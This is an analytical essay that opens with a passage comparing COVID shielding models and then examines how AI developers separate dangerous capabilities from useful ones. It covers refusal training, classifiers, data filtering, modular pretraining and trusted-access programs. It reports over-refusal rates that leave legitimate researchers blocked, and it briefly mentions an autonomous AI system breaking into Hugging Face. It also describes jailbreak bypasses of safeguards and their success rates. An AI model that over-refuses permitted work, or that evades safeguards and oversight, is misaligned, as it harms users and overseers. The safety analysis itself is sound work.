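van Bunnik, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Segmentation and shielding of the most vulnerable members of the population*, were more hopeful. They did their analysis in April and May 2020, to see whether shielding could help the UK to leave its first lockdown. They divided the population into vulnerable people (20%), the "shielders" who were their closest contacts (20%) and everyone else (60%). Separating out the shielders meant that the model could include limits or tests for the very people most likely to bring the virus in.

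The model simulated stronger protection for vulnerable people after lockdown and a partial relaxation of restrictions on everyone else. A second wave still came, but it peaked lower than the first among vulnerable people. Over the following year, about 19% of the vulnerable group caught the virus, compared with 60% of everyone else. The vulnerable group's share of severe illness fell from 80% to 55%.

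| Assumption | Smith and colleagues | van Bunnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | 7% of people, all at high risk | 20% who are vulnerable, with a further 20% who are their closest contacts |
| Everyone else | Live normally in the main scenario | Keep some restrictions |
| Length of protection | Until cases fall | Indefinite |
| Immunity after infection | Lifelong in the main scenario | One year on average |
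| Measure of success | Number of deaths | Vulnerable people's second peak of infections stays below their first |

The two models assume similar protection. Ignoring reinfections, the figures of 19% and 60% imply that vulnerable people in van Bunnik and colleagues' model had a little under a quarter as many risky encounters as everyone else. In Smith and colleagues' model, the share was about a fifth. The models differ mainly in how much virus was circulating around vulnerable people. In Smith and colleagues' model, each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune. The equivalent number after lockdown in van Bunnik and colleagues' model was about 1.6, well below its level in normal life. If it rose to 2, the second peak among vulnerable people exceeded the first.

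Keeping a second peak below the first is a modest aim. When van Bunnik and colleagues tested a stricter one, no rise in cases at all, they found very little room to relax anything. They also stressed that transmission in the general population had to stay as low as possible, through contact tracing, isolation of cases and voluntary distancing. Their result supports shielding as a way to loosen a lockdown somewhat sooner, but not the Declaration's plan for an immediate return to normal.

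*Insights from Optimal Pandemic Shielding in a Multi-Group SEIR Framework* (2020), which modelled Germany, reached a similar conclusion. It favoured stricter protection for older people, but found that combining measures, including testing and fewer contacts between groups, could keep both deaths and economic losses low even under uniform rules.

Protection also depended on adherence. In the model, if vulnerable people followed the protective measures less than 74% as well as planned, their second peak could exceed the first. The English surveys found that 58% to 63% avoided contact completely, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 74% threshold, because the model counts someone who cuts most contacts as partly adherent and the surveys do not.

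Narrowing the vulnerable group made protection less effective in the model. When van Bunnik and colleagues reduced the group from 20% of the population to the 2% at greatest risk, 27% of it caught the virus in a year instead of 19%, because more of the people around them were living with fewer restrictions. About 92% of severe illness then occurred outside the group. The UK's actual list of vulnerable people covered about 4% of people in England.

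The most useful addition to van Bunnik and colleagues' model was regular testing of the shielders, which allowed further relaxation for everyone else. Ideally, shielders would have daily symptom checks and daily tests, with same-day results so that they could stay away before they felt ill. But shielders made up a fifth of the modelled population, equivalent to about 13 million people in the UK, and van Bunnik and colleagues warned that testing too large a group would quickly overwhelm the laboratories of 2020. Care home staff were a far smaller group, and the Geneva results suggest that they would have been a good place to start testing.

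## Can dangerous AI capabilities be separated from useful ones?

A language model's useful and dangerous skills share the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so no clear boundary separates them. Developers can leave the dangerous ability in the model and try to control when it appears, or they can try to produce a model that lacks it.

For its best models, Anthropic mainly relies on safeguards. The newest versions of the public Fable and the restricted Mythos still share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so Fable could do whatever Mythos can if its safeguards failed.

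### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers usually do refusal training after a model has learned from its main body of text. They give the model examples of harmful requests, reward it for declining them, and adjust its parameters until declining becomes the likely response. Refusal training needs little extra computing, and the model can respond to the details of a request instead of rejecting a whole topic.

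But the training mostly affects when a model uses its knowledge, rather than what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described the result as a "wrapper" on top of abilities that are still there. In 2025, Anthropic tried advanced evasion attempts on a Claude model protected only by its own training, and the model blocked 14% of them.

Newer models wrongly refuse few requests on most subjects. Anthropic reported very low rates of wrongful refusal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about users' wellbeing, bias and its general usage policy. The mistakes are concentrated in dual-use fields such as cybersecurity, as the *CyberDualEval* results showed.

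*BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for checking biological designs that AI agents produce, tested how three Claude models screen biological sequences, some of them toxins. Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins (82.8%) but also 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 let every toxin through. If a refusal loses all of a request's value, the Targetedness Ratio is about 11.5 for Opus 4.8 and 2.2 for Sonnet 5, so two models from the same company can differ fivefold in how narrowly they refuse. Screening sequences is also defensive work, so refusing to look at a toxin was arguably a mistake too.

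### Screening requests and answers

Anthropic writes a "constitution" for each classifier that checks exchanges, a set of rules describing which content to allow and which to block. It trains the classifier on examples produced from these rules, then tests whether it wrongly allows or blocks content. The company can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier without changing the main model, which is how it narrowed Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026.

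The first version, in 2025, cut the success rate of those advanced evasion attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it required about 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes its successor. A probe that needs very little computing monitors the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic says it requires about 1% more computing. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

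Even a rate this low produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. The system refuses 50 out of 100,000 requests. If only one came from somebody trying to build a weapon, at least 49 of the refusals would be mistakes. Many of them would probably affect biology students and researchers, because their questions look most like the dangerous ones.

Fable's safeguards are much stricter. When Fable launched in June 2026, SC Media reported that its safeguards had blocked every offensive cyber task in tests that made no attempt to evade them. When Anthropic's automated tests did try to evade them, 5.4% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic said most of these tasks were simple, and that it had not yet seen a success on more complex and realistic ones. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence that Fable 5.1 had a critical jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting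 the model that gets past its safeguards and creates the most serious level of risk. The company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as 5.1's.

It is harder to establish how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the safeguards are as strong as before, and users were asking for similar things, then about three in five of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, the writing of exploits, and penetration testing,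 in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission.

Testers have found ways past every kind of safeguard to some degree, and Anthropic says making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Classifiers also protect a model only while the developer is running it, so if a developer wants to publish the weights, any separation of dangerous capabilities from useful ones has to be inside the model.

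### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from revealing dangerous information by leaving it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this approach on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues first used an existing language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking, so they stayed in. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the rest and remove only the worrying ones. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers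 skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set.

Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data, and tested them on questions about harmless facts that stand in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects unrelated to biology did not noticeably fall.

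The filtered models also resisted relearning dual-use biology when O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the subject. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge in a finished model, had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. The researchers argue that this gives an attacker limited help, because someone who can search for a paper can also read it. That is reasonable for a single abstract, but a model might help a novice much more by combining fifty papers and explaining the difficult parts. The test could not measure this kind of help, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from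 the abstract.

The filtering also has a drawback that O'Brien and colleagues' tests were not designed to detect. They checked for side effects with questions on high-school and college biology and on subjects outside biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because those topics overlapped too much with the material they were testing for. A virologist working on a vaccine would presumably find the filtered model much less useful, and verifying the virologist's identity would not give the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running such a model could give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing material.

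O'Brien and colleagues used small models and did not try to match the best ones of that size. By August 2025, some developers of leading models had said that they filtered their training data, but the researchers found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model may not be able to afford to retrain the model from scratch. Unlearning methods try to remove the ability by adjusting the existing parameters.

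One of these methods, circuit breaking, trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged on a set of harmless examples and to produce activity unrelated to the original on a set of harmful ones, so that the harmful knowledge becomes unusable. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking at first did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But further training on unrelated text, which companies routinely do to adapt a model to their own work, quickly brought the knowledge back, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

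Filtering and circuit breaking work better together, because circuit breaking also stops a model from using a dangerous passage that someone gives it. None of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. They also trained models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting this to make the real facts harder to learn. The false documents added nothing to filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge.

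Wybitul lists more basic problems with unlearning. Developers find it hard to define a capability, trace it to particular training data, and remove it without damaging other capabilities. Successful unlearning would also remove the capability for everyone, including people with good reasons to use it.

### Confining a subject to one part of the network

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) presents gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that avoids some of this trade-off. The researchers train a single model in which each dual-use subject has its own small module, and the developer can switch any module off. Most of the team work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

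A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a block that holds much of its knowledge. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks beside each of these, one for each subject. What happens next depends on the text the model is learning from:

- On ordinary text, training always adjusts the main part of the network. Occasionally it also turns on one of the modules at random, so that the main part learns to work whether or not a module is present.
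- On text about a dual-use subject such as virology, the main part and the virology module work together. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the main part only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Most of what is special about virology therefore ends up in the module.

When the model is in use, the developer leaves on the modules that a particular user is allowed to access and switches off the rest. Wybitul had proposed something similar in 2025, but it was only a theory then.

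Roland and colleagues scored a model by how well it predicts text on each subject compared with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the two predict equally well, and 0.6 means the model predicts only as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through its training. Their first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics and treated four topics as if they were dangerous.

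| Method | Ordinary topics | Restricted topic left on | Restricted topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Add-ons to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A good method scores high in the first two columns and low in the last two. GRAM almost exactly matches filtering, which Roland and colleagues treat as the gold standard because the model never sees the removed material. Unlearning scores reasonably well at first, but the model recovers nearly everything when someone retrains it. Even after filtering, models score well above zero on the removed topics, because a story about aliens, for example, is mostly ordinary English.

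They then tested real subjects on a model of 800 million parameters. They trained the main part on web text, general scientific papers and computer code, and the four modules on virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one, with the same total computing as an ordinary model and up to 10% more active parameters in the blocks it modifies. With four modules, a developer can also serve 16 combinations of subjects. The modules were competitive one at a time but generally got worse when more than one was on.

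GRAM also worked better when the training data was poorly labelled. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the text, the removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or add-ons. Filtering and add-ons treat an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text, so the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module has already specialized in virology, and Roland and colleagues think it absorbs most of what the model learns from such papers. No developer will label trillions of words perfectly, so this advantage may matter more in practice than the small differences in the table.

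Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and restricted every subject except virology. As the models grew, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind and became harder to recover, while ordinary ability stayed close to normal. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general language, which it can learn from any text, and that specialist knowledge makes up more of what a larger model gains.

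This is encouraging, but the best public models are far larger than 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion GRAM's virology score was higher than expected from the trend, which they attribute to their settings. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their attempt to recover the removed subjects used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect that a more determined attacker would partly succeed even against filtering.

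### Why biology is easier to separate than cybersecurity

Both the filtering and the GRAM experiments rely on dangerous knowledge being in documents that people can identify. This is often true in biology. Few people need to know how a virus evades the immune system, and much of what is known about it is in specialist papers with distinctive vocabulary, so a word search could find them. A model trained without those papers can still write software, summarize contracts and explain how cells divide.

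For biologists, the boundary between dangerous and useful capabilities is still blurred. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. After the August update, Fable 5 could help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but it still handed virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Separation in biology therefore spares nearly all users from disruption, but leaves most of the burden on biologists, a small profession.

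In cybersecurity, the useful and dangerous skills are often the same. Both depend mainly on a good understanding of code, and a model without that understanding would be useless for much of the work companies buy it for.

The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built shows the difficulty of separating dangerous capabilities from useful ones. It learned from about 40 million tokens of academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the main part of the network learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting security papers, but nobody tested whether it became worse at finding flaws in software. Roland and colleagues accept that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

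Anthropic tries to draw the line for Fable at the outputs instead. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a margin |
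| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

This scheme treats some similar activities very differently, classing taking malware apart to understand it as benign but prohibiting debugging it. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, and that in the high-risk class only context distinguishes legitimate requests from harmful ones. The company therefore planned to block that whole class until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

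Flaw-finding can be classed as high-risk or low-risk, depending on what other companies' models can do. The same request could move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. The classifier must also judge how hard a flaw is to find, possibly before anyone has found it.

Anthropic's own research contains a clear example of a skill that helps both attackers and defenders. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves its key strength, which is usually measured in bits. Each bit doubles the work of guessing a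 key, so cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64 makes a key about 18 billion billion times easier to guess.

The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery protected its future users and harmed no one. If banks and governments had already adopted it, a hostile intelligence service could have asked for the same analysis. A classifier strict enough to block that request would also have blocked the researcher's.

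Removing cryptography papers from the model's training data might have made the attack harder to find, but it would also have made the model less useful to people who design and check such schemes. It is unclear how much harder the attack would have been to find, since a model with strong general mathematical ability could work from the published description of HAWK.

Better general models also tend to be better at finding flaws. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, and that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Some of the flaws may have been in the models' training data. But an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in scans of Firefox. This helps Firefox's users as long as Mozilla finds the flaws before attackers do.

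### What would show that a capability has been separated

A refusal does not show that a model lacks an ability, and neither does a low score on a test of facts. The best evidence would come from comparing the restricted model with one that had never seen the dangerous material. If the restricted model does no better on realistic dangerous tasks, and needs about as much retraining to do them, then the developer has removed the ability rather than hidden it. GRAM passes a version of this test on children's stories, where the removed topics recovered to 0.86, compared with 0.87 in models trained without them. It has not yet been tested with realistic tasks, extensive retraining and a model as capable as those the public now uses.

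The comparison has to include people as well as models, because a filtered model can still help users understand documents they give it. Researchers could give one group of novices the restricted model and another group only a search engine, set both a safe laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one, and see whether the first group does better. To measure how much useful ability the restriction removes, they should ask virologists and security engineers to do their normal work with the restricted model. An average score over all subjects would barely fall even if the model lost all its ability in a specialty that makes up 1% of the training text.

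In cybersecurity, convincing evidence of separation would be a model that repairs flaws as well as the full model does, including flaws it must find itself, but cannot write a working attack on the same flaws even after extensive retraining. That seems unlikely, since checking a repair often means trying the attack. Researchers could test this by extending the GRAM experiment. They would move flaw reports, patches and exploit code out of the main part of the network and into the cybersecurity module, switch the module off, and measure how much worse the model became at ordinary debugging.

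## Can trusted users be kept apart from everyone else?

No developer has yet separated a model's ability to repair software from its ability to attack it, so the leading AI companies have started checking who their users are. Users who pass get fuller access to the models, including help with requests that the models refuse from everyone else.

### What applicants go through

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more demanding tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products, and has two levels above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue suits most defenders, who review code, study malware and respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for teams that attack systems with permission to test them.

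Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only organizations can apply for Red, and they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialist model. Individuals must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer checks like those banks use (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). OpenAI asks organizations about their security work and considers how much each applicant could strengthen cybersecurity overall. Paying for a contract does not guarantee access. Approved users have to turn on the looser safeguards themselves and may not extend them to their own customers.

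*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the model at each access level complied with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws together. The public version of GPT‑5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests, and the same model under Daybreak Blue complied with 2.0%. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which only Red customers can use, complied with 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still declines most of these requests because of its training.

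Red makes a model more willing to help, but adds less to its skill. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber beat Sol on one test of writing exploits, but Sol under Blue did better on a harder one at its standard length, and at finding flaws and writing them up. Most of the dangerous ability is therefore already in the model the public uses, and the scheme controls who can access that ability.

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start. Amazon's cloud service also offered the model, but only to customers on an allow-list that favoured companies the internet depends on and maintainers of open-source software (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock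 now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations.

Security workers can now apply for themselves. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gained its three tiers in October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Users per organization | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
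| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs outside evidence, such as an accreditation or credit for a recently published flaw. A small firm without either can offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic asks the organization to attest that it has security precautions such as background checks on staff.

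These checks verify a person's identity and occupation but not their intentions, so an accredited tester who sells exploits on the side would pass. Monitoring is meant to catch such a person, and Anthropic keeps data from the programme for this purpose. It usually keeps Mythos data for 30 days, though some customers have exemptions.

### Access to biological tools

Many AI tools for biology come from university laboratories that have no security department. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules that such developers could apply themselves. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The framework assigns each tool one of four risk levels and sets stricter requirements for users at higher levels.

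| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, if they also have a reason to use it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | The same, if they also have a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason to use it |

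A level 1 tool might predict whether two proteins will interact. A level 4 tool might be trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory experiments to confirm what different variants do. Keeping a tool on the developer's servers lowers the requirements by one step, because the developer can watch for unusual queries and cut off a user's access.

At level 2 the check can be as light as requiring an institutional email address. At level 4 the developer looks at grant documents and may contact a colleague of the applicant. Companies that make DNA to order go further when a sequence resembles a pathogen, and often ask for a signature from the institution's biosafety officer. The difference is reasonable because a design on a computer still has to be built.

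The case for checking users is stronger in biology than in most fields. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that filtering content would require predicting what a new protein or gene does, which nobody can do reliably. But Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that checks based on the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over new and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, describes the same difficulty with its own system and wants clear criteria for access set in advance. A developer with few staff and high turnover may also struggle to maintain any checks.

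Professional biologists can now apply for fuller access if Fable's safeguards block their work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a verification programme for life scientists alongside the one for security teams.

### The order to sort Claude users by nationality

The US government tried to sort users by nationality in June 2026, when it issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The directive arrived three days after the models came out and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

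The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying this standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company had an obvious interest in the outcome, but other laboratories can check its finding that weaker models could do the same things.

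The US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic said it also interrupts routine coding more often. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT‑5.6 to vetted partners.

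Nationality is a poor test of whether a user can be trusted. The order excluded engineers who had built the model and defenders in allied countries, but it would have allowed an American criminal to keep using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies should now consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. If companies start checking every user's nationality, the next such order will not have to shut out the whole public, but it will also be easier for a government to issue.

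### What a 99% accurate check gets wrong

Suppose a million people apply for trusted access and 100 of them are malicious. A check that is right 99% of the time stops 99 of the 100 and admits one. It also turns away 1% of the 999,900 legitimate applicants, or 9,999 people, so fewer than one in 100 of the people it rejects is malicious.

This check scores very well on Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio because it stops 99% of the misuse while blocking 1% of the legitimate use. Whether it is good enough depends on how much harm the one person who got through can do.

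A company can reduce either error with a second check, as long as the second makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Procedure | Malicious people admitted | Legitimate people turned away |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 9,999 |
| A second chance for everyone who fails | About 2 | About 100 |
| Everyone must pass both checks | About 0.01 | About 19,900 |

The second chance would admit 9,900 more legitimate people and only one more attacker if the two checks made independent mistakes, which is unlikely in practice. A forged passport that fools one reviewer will probably fool the next, so the second check needs a different kind of evidence, such as a public register of accredited firms.

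Attackers can also improve their odds by reapplying, which Anthropic allows seven days after a rejection. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who applied each week for a year would have a 41% chance of getting in. The real figure should be much lower because the company can compare new applications with old ones, though this is harder if the attacker uses another name.

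The 99% figure is an assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic give no error rates in their guides to these schemes, and nobody knows how many applicants are malicious. OpenAI has admitted to one mistake, a technical fault in its verification process. It then withdrew access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. People who are wrongly rejected may have little recourse, because OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

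### False, shared and stolen accounts

Anthropic tries to prevent sharing by limiting the number of users. If an organization in one of the upper two tiers exceeds its user limit on the company's developer platform, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Security firms that work for clients need a separate approval. Usually, their own staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work. Rules like these help prevent careless sharing, but they do little to stop an approved user from secretly asking the model questions on somebody else's behalf.

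To guard against theft, OpenAI now requires individual members to log in with a physical security key, a small device whose secret cannot be copied. Anthropic's Defense Access will accept API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model, until December 15, 2026. These keys must expire within seven days, so a stolen one works for a week at most. Stricter login rules can also shut out legitimate users, since an OpenAI user who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

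There is little public evidence of actual breaches. FeedBagel, the news aggregator that carried *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, also carried a headline that unauthorized users had reached Mythos. A headline is weak evidence, but such a breach would be unsurprising with about 50 partner organizations, each with its own staff and contractors.

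Checking users also does not stop a model from misbehaving without being asked. The autonomous system that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and the break-in did not require an outsider to pass an identity check. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry a risk of misalignment, meaning they pursue something other than what their users want. It advises customers to run these models in isolation and have a second system review risky actions.

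### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation gets around the boundary without a security breach. The rival only has to ask a strong model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the replies. At Anthropic's list price for Mythos 5.2, $40 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000, a trivial sum for a company that trains large models.

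A rival trying to copy a model by querying it has to send many queries, which makes it easier to detect. Carter and Butchello's interviewees noted that even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of someone's queries can reveal unusual use. A rival would therefore spread its queries over many accounts, which identity checks make harder because each account needs a plausible person behind it. Restricted tiers also limit what a rival can copy. If the public model refuses to write exploits, the rival gets few exploits to learn from, though the model's answers on ordinary code may still teach the general skill needed to find flaws.

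Distillation accounts for an uncertain share of open-weight models' progress. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, the simplest explanation for the strength of GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, is that Z.ai is very good at its work. If so, a perfect defence against distillation would delay such models only a little.

### How far behind are the open models?

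Z.ai said on August 14 that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released the weights on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the latest figure for cybersecurity in *Open-weight models*.

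| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave models 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level. It also set them a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In the long attack, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results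 show what models can do against a weak target.

AISI's estimate of the lag fell over the year. Epoch AI's October estimate does not show that the lag widened again, because the two groups used different tests. Either estimate could also be too high or too low. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks underestimate the true gap by almost a factor of two.

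The open models also cost less to run. One attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, AISI simply asked again a few times.

Mythos Preview appeared in early April 2026. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one of similar ability would be due in October or November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 made some of the largest jumps in ability it had seen, and open-weight models may take longer to match them.

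Several strong open-weight models have come out since. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October, The Next Web reported that month. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but at ten times the cost. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI (December 2026). These scores measure ordinary programming, so they don't show whether any of the three can attack systems as well as Mythos Preview could.

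### What a few months are worth

Supporters of trusted access reply that a delay of months is still worth having if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. OpenAI describes a narrowing window for defenders to prepare, and AISI calls the lag preparation time.

The value of defenders' head start depends on how quickly flaws get fixed. Suppose defenders find 10,000 serious flaws on the day they get a new model, and every two months software makers fix half of the remaining flaws and users install the fixes. After a four-month head start, 2,500 flaws would remain, and after seven months about 900. If halving the number takes a year instead, about 7,900 would remain after four months and 6,700 after seven.

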